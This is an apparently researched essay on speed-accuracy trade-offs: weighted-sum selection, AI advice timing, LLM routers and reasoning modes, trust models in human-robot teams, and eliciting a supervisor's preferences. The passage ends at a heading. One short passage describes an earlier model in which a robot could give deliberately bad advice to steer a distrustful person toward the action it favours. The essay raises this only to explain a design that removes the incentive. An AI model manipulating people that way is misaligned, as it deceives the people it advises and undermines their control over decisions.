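A system that maximizes a weighted sum of speed and accuracy may be unable to choose a compromise between them, and neither more training nor better estimates of the weights can fix this. Suppose a drone has three modes, scored from 0 to 1 for speed and accuracy. The fast mode scores (1, 0), the balanced mode (0.45, 0.45) and the careful mode (0, 1). The balanced mode is on the Pareto frontier, since it is more accurate than the fast mode and faster than the careful one. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on speed, the weighted sums are 1 − w, 0.45 and w, respectively. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the drone always chooses the fast or the careful mode.

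| Mode | Weighted sum, w = 0.3 | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | Largest weighted shortfall, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (1, 0) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Balanced (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Careful (0, 1) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A supervisor who wants a reasonable amount of both speed and accuracy can't get it by changing w, because the drone jumps from its fastest mode to its most careful one as w passes 0.5. Lu and colleagues distinguish the whole frontier from the convex coverage set, which is the part that some set of weights can select. The balanced mode lies outside that set, in a dent in the frontier.

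Whether the dent matters depends on whether results can be averaged. A drone that used the fast mode for half its jobs and the careful mode for the other half would average 0.5 on both objectives, compared with 0.45 for the balanced mode. If only the averages count, nothing is lost when the weighted sum excludes the balanced mode. But a rescue supervisor would probably not accept an average achieved by searching half the rubble with no accuracy at all.

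The choice of scale can also create dents in the frontier. The drift-diffusion model's frontier has none when time is measured in seconds, so each exchange rate between time and accuracy selects exactly one threshold. If speed is instead measured in decisions per second of deliberation, the fast part of the same frontier curves inwards, and no weights select a threshold there. An engineer whose system keeps jumping between extremes should therefore check the units before attributing the jumps to the supervisor's preferences.

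The simplest remedy is to set a minimum for each objective. If the supervisor requires at least 0.4 on both, only the balanced mode qualifies. This works well when the supervisor has a real limit in mind, but a limit set slightly too high can rule out every mode.

Another remedy keeps the weights but changes how the system combines them. The system measures how far each mode falls short of the best score on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and chooses the mode whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the example, it selects the balanced mode when w is between about 0.35 and 0.65, and an extreme mode otherwise. A supervisor can also name a desired result and have the computer look for the closest attainable one, as in the method by Wierzbicki and colleagues that Sheridan described. If the supervisor asks for 0.5 on both objectives, the balanced mode is the closest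 of the three.

For a learned system, these remedies may require more than applying a new formula after training. If engineers trained and kept only policies that were best for some weighted sum of the objectives, the balanced policy may not exist when the supervisor asks for it.

### Changing how the system helps

Sometimes the system advises and a person makes the decision, as when the drones' supervisor judges a suspected casualty. The system can then change the pair's speed and accuracy by changing when and how it advises. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens.

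An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a weaker but acceptable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation and a short explanation before they answered. Others answered first and could then revise. A third arrangement randomly mixed these two kinds of help with puzzles that had no help, and a smaller comparison group had no help at all. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without on-screen timers. The table leaves out the mixed arrangement, and acceptable medicines count as half correct in the accuracy scores.

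| Help from the AI system | Accuracy, no timer | Time per puzzle, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Time per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86 s | 51% | 44 s |
| Recommendation first | 77% | 76 s | 74% | 41 s |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 s | 76% | 55 s |

Without timers, the two kinds of help led to similar accuracy and took about the same time. With timers, showing the recommendation first saved 14 seconds per puzzle but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Taken at face value, these figures favour showing it first if the supervisor would give up more than about 1.4 points of accuracy to save ten seconds. The accuracy difference was not statistically significant, so the true break-even point could be quite different.

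People also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance, or how often someone gave the AI system's answer when it was wrong or second-best. They split people into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and someone's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. Under time pressure, the more overreliant people scored 55% on hard puzzles when the recommendation came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The less overreliant people scored about the same on hard puzzles either way, and were faster when the recommendation came first.

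A system could use this pattern to choose the form of help for each person and puzzle. When time is short, it might make an overreliant person answer hard puzzles before seeing the recommendation, and show the recommendation immediately in other cases. The analysis behind this idea was exploratory, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test such a system. The system would also need to estimate separately how a person uses advice and how they value time, because someone who copies a wrong recommendation may be in a hurry or may simply not have noticed the mistake.

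Switching between forms of help can change how people use them. Without timers, people overrelied on recommendations shown first more when these were mixed with other kinds of help than when they appeared every time. This effect did not appear under time pressure, which had already raised overreliance. In another experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. People who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared. A system that restores its old settings after an emergency therefore can't assume that the supervisor will be as careful as before.

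### Fast and slow modes in AI assistants

AI assistants involve a similar choice, because a language model can often answer hard questions better if it reasons longer first. The user can set the amount of reasoning, or a program called a router can decide which model or mode handles each request.

A router can sometimes choose a model without any information about the user's preferences. *Accuracy Is Speed* (Yoshimura, van de Beek and Chiba, 2026) considers tasks where a wrong answer leads to another attempt. If each attempt takes L seconds and succeeds with probability Q, independently of the others, the average time to a correct answer is L/Q. A model that takes two seconds and succeeds 40% of the time needs five seconds on average. One that takes three seconds and succeeds 90% of the time needs about 3.3, so the slower model gets the user a correct answer sooner.

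Their router estimates Q from the length and language of the request, and L from the model's usual speed and current queue. It also avoids models that have already failed on the same request. They tested it with five fairly small models, which had to look up entries in long lists of random codes in English, Japanese and Chinese. In most settings, it reduced the average time to a correct answer compared with routers that only balanced the load or kept each user on the same machine. One model did well on medium-length lists but failed badly on longer ones, and a router that ignores accuracy cannot take that into account.

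This approach needs no exchange rate between speed and accuracy because it counts errors only as lost time. It works if somebody can recognise a wrong answer and try again. If a person acts on a wrong answer about a medicine, they suffer more than a delay, and the router would need to know how much that person values accuracy.

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router with more varied inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to "think hard about this". The last is a command, and the others describe the state of the task. OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred particular responses, and how often answers were correct.

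Some of these training signals are better evidence than others of how users value time. Correctness doesn't show how long someone would have waited for an answer. A preference between two finished answers may not show this either, if both are already on the screen and the user doesn't have to wait for them. Switching to the slower model is more informative because the user accepts a delay in the hope of a better answer. However, they might also have switched because they had heard that the model was better or disliked the fast one's tone. If a router pools these signals across users, it learns what suits them on average, which may not suit a particular user.

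Fortune (2025) reported that many users blamed the router for problems with the launch. A provider that pays for the computing may also prefer a different balance from its users. The Decoder noted that many users found the router opaque, and that by GPT-5.4 the automatic option had moved into a configuration menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that on 14 September 2026 the company began retiring automatic switching from the fast mode to the reasoning mode for Plus and Pro subscribers, except for safety purposes.

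Those subscribers now mostly choose a level themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, though not every plan includes all of them. Free users can select Think for harder questions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, the assistant can still add reasoning automatically for business customers who have selected Instant. A setting called Higher intelligence controls this, and the extra reasoning may count against the user's allowance.

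Choosing by hand avoids errors in estimating the user's preference, but the user has to judge how hard a question is before seeing an answer. When someone reaches a limit on reasoning, ChatGPT may continue with another model, so the balance between speed and accuracy can change without the user choosing it. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still reasoning and add more later. This shortens the wait, but someone who acts on the first part may miss a later correction.

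Developers can set reasoning effort separately from the speed of the service. OpenAI offers five effort levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, and separate Fast and Ultrafast modes for GPT-6 Astra. Raising the effort generally makes answers more accurate but slower. Faster service for the same model costs more, which makes cost a third objective. A user who pays for Ultrafast has shown that they value speed, but not that they would accept more errors to get it.

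A user's choice of effort level also doesn't show how much extra time they would accept for a given gain in accuracy. In an internal OpenAI evaluation on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. A user who had chosen a slower level because the old fast mode made too many mistakes might now prefer the fast one. However, ChatGPT keeps users at the same thinking level when it moves them from an older model to GPT-6, so they can benefit from a different level only if they decide to try one.

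## Why trust depends on a matching trade-off

Changing how a system weighs speed against accuracy takes engineering effort, so it should bring some benefit. Hussein and colleagues expected supervisors to trust a system more when its weights matched their own. This prediction follows almost directly from the definition of trust, but it is hard to test because people may also trust a machine for being reliable or for agreeing with them.

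### From goals to trust

Lee and See define trust in terms of an individual's goals. Two supervisors with different goals could therefore agree about how fast and accurate a drone is and still have good reason to trust it to different degrees.

Suppose a fast search aid scores 0.9 for speed and 0.6 for accuracy, while a careful one scores 0.5 and 0.9. A supervisor who gives speed a weight of 0.8 and accuracy 0.2 would value the fast aid at 0.84 and the careful one at 0.58. A second supervisor with the weights reversed would value them at 0.66 and 0.82. If trust follows these values, the first supervisor will trust the fast aid more and the second will trust the careful one more, even though both have judged the aids correctly.

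Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. But what a machine can do for a supervisor depends on what the supervisor wants, so two supervisors can trust the same machine to different degrees and both be well calibrated. Training and explanations won't help a supervisor who already understands a team of drones but dislikes how they balance speed and accuracy.

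People can also trust one function or mode of a machine without trusting the others. A supervisor might trust the drones' slow second look but not their quick first pass, and a single trust rating would hide the difference.

A mismatch probably won't always affect trust. Lee and See note that trust is irrelevant when a person doesn't depend on the machine for anything related to their goals. The mismatch should also have little effect if the supervisor can't see its consequences, or if the supervisor's weights and the system's usually lead to the same action.

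### Trust that follows reliability

Many models of trust leave out the person's goals. In Gao and Lee's model, as described in a survey by Hussein and colleagues, trust depends on how well the person thinks the automation performs, and self-confidence depends on how well they think they perform themselves. The difference between trust and self-confidence determines whether the person relies on the automation. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), trust changes with a robot's successes and failures, and the size of the change depends on the person's experience, their general tendency to trust and the robot's transparency. People in this model can differ in how readily they trust a robot, but they all count the same outcomes as successes.

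There is good evidence that reliability matters. It affected both trust and reliance in the swarm experiment by Hussein and colleagues. In the simulations in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), a robot that detected threats more accurately was trusted more by the end, at least when trust had started fairly high.

These results are consistent with the argument from goals. If everyone agrees on which recommendations are good, a more reliable machine serves everyone's goals better, and both accounts predict more trust. The two accounts differ only when the same recommendation can be right for one person and wrong for another.

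Some earlier models made trust depend on the automation's reliability and others on its speed. In 2019, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass combined the two in *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation*, which simulates how quantities influence one another over time. In their model, the automation's speed and reliability both affect trust, trust affects how often the person relies on the automation, and reliance affects how the mission goes. The model also includes a speed-accuracy compromise, which represents how important each quality seems to the person when they decide whether to rely on the automation.

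The researchers calibrated and evaluated the model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid while supervising a swarm that searched for and collected targets. The model closely reproduced how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. This shows that a model with such a compromise can describe people's behaviour, but not that people who cared more about accuracy trusted an accurate aid more. To test that, an experimenter would need to measure each person's preference first, then give them aids that did and didn't match it.

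### Counting successes by the person's own weights

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, included the person's goals in their definition of success. In their study, a participant plays a soldier searching a town for gunmen. At each building, a robot adviser recommends either going straight in, which saves time but risks injury, or sending an armoured robot in first. The participant makes the final choice.

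Every outcome involves some loss of health and time, and the person's weights determine how much each loss matters. Once the person knows whether a gunman was inside, the model compares the recommended action with the alternative. The recommendation counts as a success if the recommended action was at least as good by the person's weights, and as a failure otherwise.

Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is

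trust = α / (α + β)

Each success increases α by one fixed amount, and each failure increases β by another. These amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person, so the model can describe people who start out sceptical or who react more strongly to failures than to successes.

In an invented case, α and β both start at 2, so trust starts at 0.5. A success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 2 to β. An injury and the delay from using the armoured robot each carry a 10-point penalty before weighting, as in a later simulation by the same researchers. The adviser recommends going straight in at the first nine buildings, three of which contain gunmen. At the tenth, it recommends the armoured robot, but the building is empty.

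Ana gives health a weight of 0.3 and time a weight of 0.7. For her, an injury carries a penalty of 3 and the delay a penalty of 7, so going straight in was right all nine times. The only failure was the unnecessary delay at the tenth building. Ben's weights are reversed, so he also counts the three injuries as failures and sees six successes.

| | Successes | Failures | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
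| Ana (health 0.3, time 0.7) | 9 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Ben (health 0.7, time 0.3) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 0.44 |

The adviser did exactly the same things for both of them. If this pattern continued, Ana's trust would approach 0.82 and Ben's 0.43.

Trust lost early also takes a long time to recover. If the adviser adopted Ben's weights after the tenth building, Ben would need 20 successes in a row to trust it as much as Ana already does. A system that has to learn a supervisor's preferences from scratch may therefore lose trust that it can't fully regain during a short mission.

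### From trust to acceptance

The model also predicts whether the person will accept the next recommendation:

probability of acceptance = t + (1 − t) × q

Here t is current trust and q is the probability that the person would have chosen the recommended action without advice. The person follows the recommendation with probability t. Otherwise they decide for themselves, and may still choose the recommended action.

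If Ben would have gone straight in anyway 40% of the time, he accepts that recommendation with probability 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.4, or about 0.67. At 90%, the probability rises to 0.94, although his trust in the adviser is unchanged. Ana, who has much more trust but a q of 0.5, would accept only 87% of the time. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of trust when the advice is obvious.

Bhat and colleagues chose this rule partly to avoid a problem in earlier work by Guo and colleagues, where a person who distrusts the robot may do the opposite of what it recommends. A robot that expects this can steer the person toward the action its objective function favors by giving bad advice, unless that function also rewards gaining trust. Under the newer rule, a distrustful person ignores the advice and decides alone, so a robot with the same weights as the person gains nothing from misleading them.

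### Three versions of the adviser

Bhat and colleagues reported two experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, with 54 University of Michigan students in total. In each mission, a participant searched 40 sites. A drone reported the chance of a gunman at the next site, the adviser made its recommendation, and the participant chose whether to use the armoured robot. Using the robot took about 15 seconds, while meeting a gunman without it reduced health by five points. After each site, participants saw what had happened and rated their trust on a slider while the mission clock was stopped.

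Each participant carried out three missions, one with each version of the adviser, in varying order. The fixed adviser assumed that the participant's weights matched its own. The learning-only adviser estimated the participant's weights from their choices but used the estimate only to predict their trust and behaviour. The adapting adviser estimated the weights and adopted them.

In the first experiment, with 30 people, the adviser started with a prior based on data from earlier participants in the same student population, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, with 24 people, it started with a prior that made every possible weight equally likely.

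| | Average trust | Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | Intention to rely, out of 7 | Workload | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Informed prior** | | | | | |
| Fixed | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 37 | 61 |
| Learning only | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 34 | 60 |
| Adapting | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 39 | 56 |
| **Uninformed prior** | | | | | |
| Fixed | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 38 | 46 |
| Learning only | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 40 | 49 |
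| Adapting | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 31 | 52 |

With an uninformed prior, people's trust in the adapting adviser averaged 0.64 by the last site, compared with 0.33 for the fixed adviser and 0.35 for the learning-only one. They also accepted more of the adapting adviser's advice, felt less frustrated and believed they had performed better. The learning-only adviser earned almost no more trust than the fixed one, so estimating someone's preferences seems to do little for trust unless the system acts on them.

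With an informed prior, adaptation made no significant difference to trust. Bhat and colleagues explain that the adviser already had roughly the right weights, which left little room for improvement. Participants trusted the fixed adviser with the informed prior slightly more than the adapting adviser that had to learn from scratch. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups were different people, but it favours starting with good data on similar users where available.

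### How bad was the starting guess?

The benefit of adapting depends on how badly the system behaves without adapting. In the 2023 version of the study, the fixed adviser used the average weights from the uninformed prior, 0.5 on health and 0.5 on time. Weighting the two equally may not have been neutral.

In the simulation, an injury and the delay each carry a penalty of 10. With equal weights, using the armoured robot adds a certain penalty of 5 to avoid a possible penalty of 5, so it only breaks even when a gunman is certain to be there and is otherwise the worse choice. The result differs under the experiments' measure of team performance, where the 15-second delay is 1% of the 25 minutes allowed and an injury takes 5% of the soldier's health, if health starts at 100. On that scale, with equal weights, the armoured robot is the better choice whenever the chance of a gunman is above 20%.

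If the experimental adviser used costs like those in the simulation, the fixed version probably gave rash advice to people who mostly wanted to protect the soldier. The gain of about 0.2 in trust would then come from correcting a serious mismatch, so it would be weak evidence of how much fine-tuning helps when a system's balance is already reasonable.

### Why intention to rely fell

In the experiment with the informed prior, people said they would be less willing to rely on the adapting adviser than on the fixed one. Bhat and colleagues had not expected this and suggested that even small changes in the weights had made the advice less predictable.

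*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. People repeatedly shared a road with a robot that had to merge into their lane. One version gave way, another asserted itself, and a third switched between the two from one encounter to the next. People rated the switching robot as less predictable than the one that gave way (median 4 versus 6). They also trusted it less (3 versus 5), but more than the robot that always asserted itself (2). However, the switching robot sometimes pushed in, which gave people another reason to distrust it. It also switched to keep its influence over them, not to match their preferences.

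The drop in intention to rely could also be due to chance. The table and the other two trust measures give seven comparisons for each experiment, and this was the only significant difference with the informed prior. If the seven were independent and there were no true differences, at least one would reach the usual 5% threshold about 30% of the time. The adapting adviser may also have learned from a few misleading choices and moved away from a starting estimate that was already good.

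### Better liked, but not clearly better

Team performance did not differ significantly between the advisers in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues measured performance by multiplying the percentages of health and time remaining by the participant's stated weight on each, then adding the results. Because this measure accounts for the participant's preferences, teams whose adviser matches those preferences should score higher.

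The adapting adviser's average score was six points higher than the fixed adviser's with an uninformed prior and almost six points lower with an informed one. Individual scores varied widely, so experiments of this size could have missed a real six-point difference in either direction. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* (2024), a press release about the work, says that team performance improved, but the significant improvement was in how well participants thought they had performed.

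*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* gives a plausible reason for the lack of a difference. Participants could see the drone's estimate of the threat and the likely search times, which was usually enough to make a good decision without advice. They acted in much the same way with every adviser, and the adaptive adviser learned to recommend what they would have done anyway.

The acceptance rule gives a rough check on this. Putting the second experiment's average trust and acceptance into the formula gives a q of about 0.49 for the fixed adviser and 0.69 for the adapting one. By this calculation, higher trust alone would have raised acceptance from 70% to 82%. The remaining rise to 89% came from the higher q, meaning that people were more likely to choose the advised action without being told. These figures are approximate because a trust rating on a slider is not the same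 as the probability in the model.

Trust may also have increased because people trust an adviser that agrees with them, whether or not it helps. Lee and See describe a similar effect, in which people more readily accept software that seems to share their personality. For example, dominant users prefer firm instructions and submissive users prefer tentative suggestions. An adviser with the person's weights will usually agree with them, so these experiments can't separate the effect of agreeing with the person from the effect of serving their goals.

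One way to separate the effects of shared goals and agreement on trust would be to give the adviser the person's weights and much better information. The adviser would then disagree with the person fairly often but usually be right. Trust should rise despite the disagreements if it depends on shared goals, but fall, at least at first, if it depends mainly on agreement.

### When a mismatch does little harm

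*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* also includes a simulation of many combinations of human and robot weights. When gunmen were at 70% of sites, trust ended very low if a cautious human had a risk-taking adviser, or the reverse. At 30%, mismatched weights reduced trust much less, because risky advice rarely led to an injury.

The mismatch also mattered in only one direction when the researchers compared an adapting adviser with one whose weight was fixed at 0.5. Simulated people who cared more about health trusted the adapting adviser more. Those who cared more about time trusted both about equally, because the fixed adviser already recommended going straight in. People with different weights can therefore want the same action, and in that case a system gains nothing by telling them apart.

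The simulation assumes that people judge success by their own weights and gain or lose trust accordingly, so its results show what follows from that assumption but can't confirm that real people behave this way.

When both human and adviser were extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched. For someone with a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time, using the armoured robot is worthwhile whenever the chance of a gunman is above about 11%. The adviser is therefore correct to recommend it at a building with a 20% chance. But four times out of five there is no gunman, and the model counts the recommendation as a failure because it wasted time. With the step sizes used for Ana and Ben, a long series of such buildings would push trust towards 0.11.

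People don't always judge precautions by how things turned out. Someone who buys fire insurance rarely regrets it just because their house didn't burn down. But just before rating their trust, participants in the experiments saw whether a gunman had been present, which may have encouraged them to judge in hindsight. A supervisor who can see both the result and the risk estimated at the time of the decision has a better basis for judging a cautious machine.

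### Other evidence

The published studies by Bhat and colleagues are less independent than they look. The user study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* has the same 24 participants and results as the second experiment. In the 2023 paper, 12 engineering students worked with the same three advisers, using an uninformed prior, and also trusted the adapting one most. The researchers were still collecting data at the time, so those 12 are probably among the 24. The main finding therefore seems to rest on one group of 24 students.

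*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a study by Natarajan and colleagues in which people had more trust in autonomous vehicles that continuously adapted their driving style to their passengers' changing preferences. A preference about driving style is closer to a preference about speed, although a passenger may like a style because it is comfortable.

Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, simulated a robot that inferred its partner's attitude to risk and planned around it. This robot behaved more predictably than one that assumed its partner was rational, and its team performed and coordinated better. This suggests that adapting need not make a system harder to predict, but the partner was simulated too, so the result is not evidence about people's trust. Partners who have to coordinate their movements can anticipate each other more easily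 once they share an attitude to risk. This could explain why performance improved here but not in the search for gunmen, where people could act well on their own.

### From safety to accuracy

None of these preference-matching studies traded speed against accuracy directly. The Michigan press release gives speed and accuracy as an example of conflicting objectives, but participants traded time against a soldier's health. The armoured robot reduced the harm from a wrong guess about a building, but it did not make anyone's judgement more accurate.

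Participants could easily see injuries and learned the truth about every site immediately, so they could tell whether the advice had helped them. In a drone search, the supervisor sees the time that a fast sweep saves but may never learn about the casualty it missed. A supervisor who values accuracy highly could keep trusting a system that misses casualties, because most of its failures remain hidden. False alarms are much more visible, and might reduce trust even if the supervisor minds them less than missed casualties.

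*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) compared a fast but less accurate AI assistant with a slow but accurate one in a virtual-reality drone task with 17 operators. When the advice was misleading, operators were right 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one. The paper attributes this to operators complying immediately and blindly with the fast assistant but hesitating when the slow one's advice arrived. The experiment did not match assistants to operators' preferences, and because speed and accuracy changed together, it can't show which caused the difference. The results suggest that an assistant's timing can change how people use its advice, whatever they think about the trade-off.

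The informed prior probably worked unusually well in the Michigan experiments because the participants were so alike. They were students, about 22 years old on average, and most wanted to protect the soldier. A shared default would suit a more varied group less well, and adapting to each person might help more. The students also decided every action themselves, whereas someone supervising several drones must let the machines make many choices. A mismatch could do more damage there, because the supervisor has to notice it and intervene.

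More trust isn't always better. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who reported higher trust in an AI assistant accepted its advice more often, including when it was wrong. Overreliance was greatest at trust ratings of 9 and 10, while people with ratings below 5 most often rejected advice that would have helped them. The correlation between trust and overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78 across tasks, but these figures come from decisions grouped by trust level, which usually gives a stronger correlation than individual decisions would. A drone system that adopts its supervisor's weights but still mistakes rocks for people might therefore gain enough trust that the supervisor stops checking its alerts.

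## Asking the supervisor about the trade-off

The most direct way to learn how much accuracy a supervisor would give up to save time is to ask, which is called elicitation. Elicitation methods range from a slider that takes a second to move to a series of choices between search plans. Each can produce a value of λ, but the value depends partly on which method is used.

### Five ways to ask

Suppose the drones can take from 10 to 30 minutes to search a block of rubble, and their accuracy rises from 70% at the fastest setting to 95% at the slowest. Then λ is measured in percentage points of accuracy per minute.

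A slider between "faster" and "more accurate" takes the least effort. If the planner scores each objective from 0 (the worst available) to 1 (the best), a slider that puts weight w on accuracy gives

λ = ((1 − w) / w) × (accuracy range / time range)

With the slider at w = 0.6, λ is (0.4 / 0.6) × (25 / 20), or about 0.83 points per minute. The supervisor only has to move the slider once, but can't tell what 0.6 means in minutes. An engineer can display the predicted time and accuracy beside the slider, so that the supervisor picks an operating point and the system works out λ from the frontier. If the supervisor stops where the last minute added 1.0 points of accuracy and the next would add 0.8, λ is between 0.8 and 1.0. This estimate is reliable only if the predictions are right and the supervisor tried the neighbouring settings.

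With direct weights, the supervisor says how important each objective is, for example by dividing 100 points between them. A split of 60 for accuracy and 40 for speed means w = 0.6, and the same formula gives λ. This takes a little more thought than a slider, and the supervisor doesn't see how the weights will affect the system's behavior.

Swing weighting starts from the worst case on both objectives, such as a search that takes 30 minutes and is 70% accurate. The supervisor decides which objective they would rather improve to its best level and gives that improvement 100 points. They then rate the other improvement against it. If they give 100 points to raising accuracy from 70% to 95% and 60 to cutting the time from 30 minutes to 10, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 4 points and each minute saved is worth 3, so λ is 0.75. The supervisor has to keep four numbers in mind, but judges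 two specific changes instead of the importance of accuracy in general.

An indifference question elicits the exchange rate directly, for example, "How many extra seconds would you let the search take for one more point of accuracy?" If the answer is 90 seconds, a minute is worth 60/90 of a point, so λ is about 0.67. One answer is enough in principle, but few people have such a number ready, and one point of accuracy is hard to picture, so a larger step may be easier. The question could instead be, "If a 20-minute search is 90% accurate, how accurate would a 12-minute search need to be for you to consider it just as good?" If the answer is 85%, the supervisor would give up five points to save eight minutes, so λ is about 0.63, close to the first estimate.

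Finally, the system can ask the supervisor to choose between two searches. This is the easiest question to answer, but each answer reveals little, so the system has to ask several.

### Working out λ from a choice

Suppose search A takes 12 minutes and is 84% accurate, while search B takes 20 minutes and is 90% accurate. A is eight minutes faster but six points less accurate, so the two are equally good when λ is 6/8, or 0.75 points per minute. If people always picked the option they valued more, choosing A would show that λ was above 0.75.

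People are less consistent than that, so researchers usually use a logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

Here U, the value of each search, is its accuracy in points minus λ times its length in minutes. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the higher-valued option.

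In this example, U_A − U_B = 8λ − 6. Suppose β is 0.5 and the system starts with three equally likely values of λ. When the supervisor chooses A, the system multiplies each starting probability by the chance that someone with that λ would have chosen A, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| λ (points per minute) | U_A − U_B | Chance of choosing A | Probability before | Probability after choosing A |
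|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 10 | 99% | 33% | 50% |

The system now assigns the highest probability to λ = 2, but λ = 0.5 is still possible, because a supervisor with that value would choose A about a quarter of the time.

β is also unknown in practice. After the supervisor has made enough choices, the system can fit one coefficient for accuracy and another for minutes, then divide the second by the first to get λ. β scales both coefficients equally, so it cancels out. It still matters for judging how certain the estimate is, because inconsistent choices give less information about λ.

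### Choosing the next question

A good next question is one whose answer the system can't predict now but could if it knew λ. Engineers measure this as expected information, in bits, and a yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit. The table continues the example, using the probabilities after the supervisor chose A.

| What the faster search saves and loses | λ at which the two are equal | Expected information |
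|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes, 6 points (the same question again) | 0.75 | 0.27 bits |
| 8 minutes, 12 points | 1.5 | 0.53 bits |
| 1 minute, 1.5 points | 1.5 | 0.02 bits |
| 1 minute, 20 points | 20 | almost 0 |

The second question is the best because it separates the two most likely values of λ, 1 and 2. If the supervisor picks the slower search, the probability that λ is 1 rises to 63%. The third question has the same break-even point as the second, but its two searches are so alike that the supervisor would choose almost at random whatever their λ. The last question is useless because everyone would give the same answer.

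Choosing questions this way may reduce the number needed by less than the table suggests. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons and found that picking uncertain pairs was only modestly better than picking pairs at random. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor has a fixed λ and that their mistakes are random. Experiments on how people answer such questions cast doubt on both assumptions.

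### Weights that ignore the range

Suppose the next block is smaller, and the slowest search takes 15 minutes instead of 30. The fastest still takes 10, and accuracy still runs from 70% to 95%. The time range has shrunk from 20 minutes to 5, so going from the slowest search to the fastest now matters much less. A supervisor whose λ is still 0.83 should raise w from 0.60 to 0.86. If they leave it at 0.60, λ becomes 3.3, and the drones will give up four times as much accuracy to save a minute.

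When the range of outcomes changes, people tend to adjust their weights in the right direction but by too little. Von Nitzsch and Weber found this in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) by varying the range and asking for weights again. The error was smaller when they derived the weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly.

The two researchers also devised an index of how well people adjust their weights, which is 0 if the weights don't change at all and 1 if they change as much as they should. Their results averaged 0.34, according to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009). *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods, and Monat gives the scores as 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to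 0.78 for trade-off questions, which resemble the indifference questions above. Swing weighting therefore removes much of the error in return for the extra effort, and indifference questions remove at most a little more.

People probably ignore the range when they set weights because they treat a weight as a statement of their general values. Someone who says that accuracy matters more than speed may mean it as a principle, without considering whether the time at stake is 5 minutes or 20. Monat describes experiments by Beattie and Baron in which people ignored the range in five of six cases. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that people could not relate to anything they knew.

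Monat accepts this habit and keeps the scale fixed instead. The supervisor decides once, from experience, which search time should score 0 and which should score 10, and the planner uses that scale for every block. If the times for a block differ by only five minutes, their scores then differ only slightly. Monat shows why stretching small differences is dangerous with an example of three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100. A buyer gives price 70% of the weight, and the scoring rule stretches the $200 difference across the whole scale from 0 to 10. The cheapest car then scores 7 overall and the most expensive scores 3, although the cheapest is the worst, or tied for worst, on everything else.

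A fixed scale prevents this error, but the supervisor has to choose sensible end points. A drone system has a simpler option because both of its objectives have natural units. It can ask the supervisor for λ in points per minute and calculate w for each block. The scores for trade-off questions suggest that even this λ would shift somewhat with the ranges in the question, so the examples should resemble the searches the drones will make.

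### Choosing and matching give different answers

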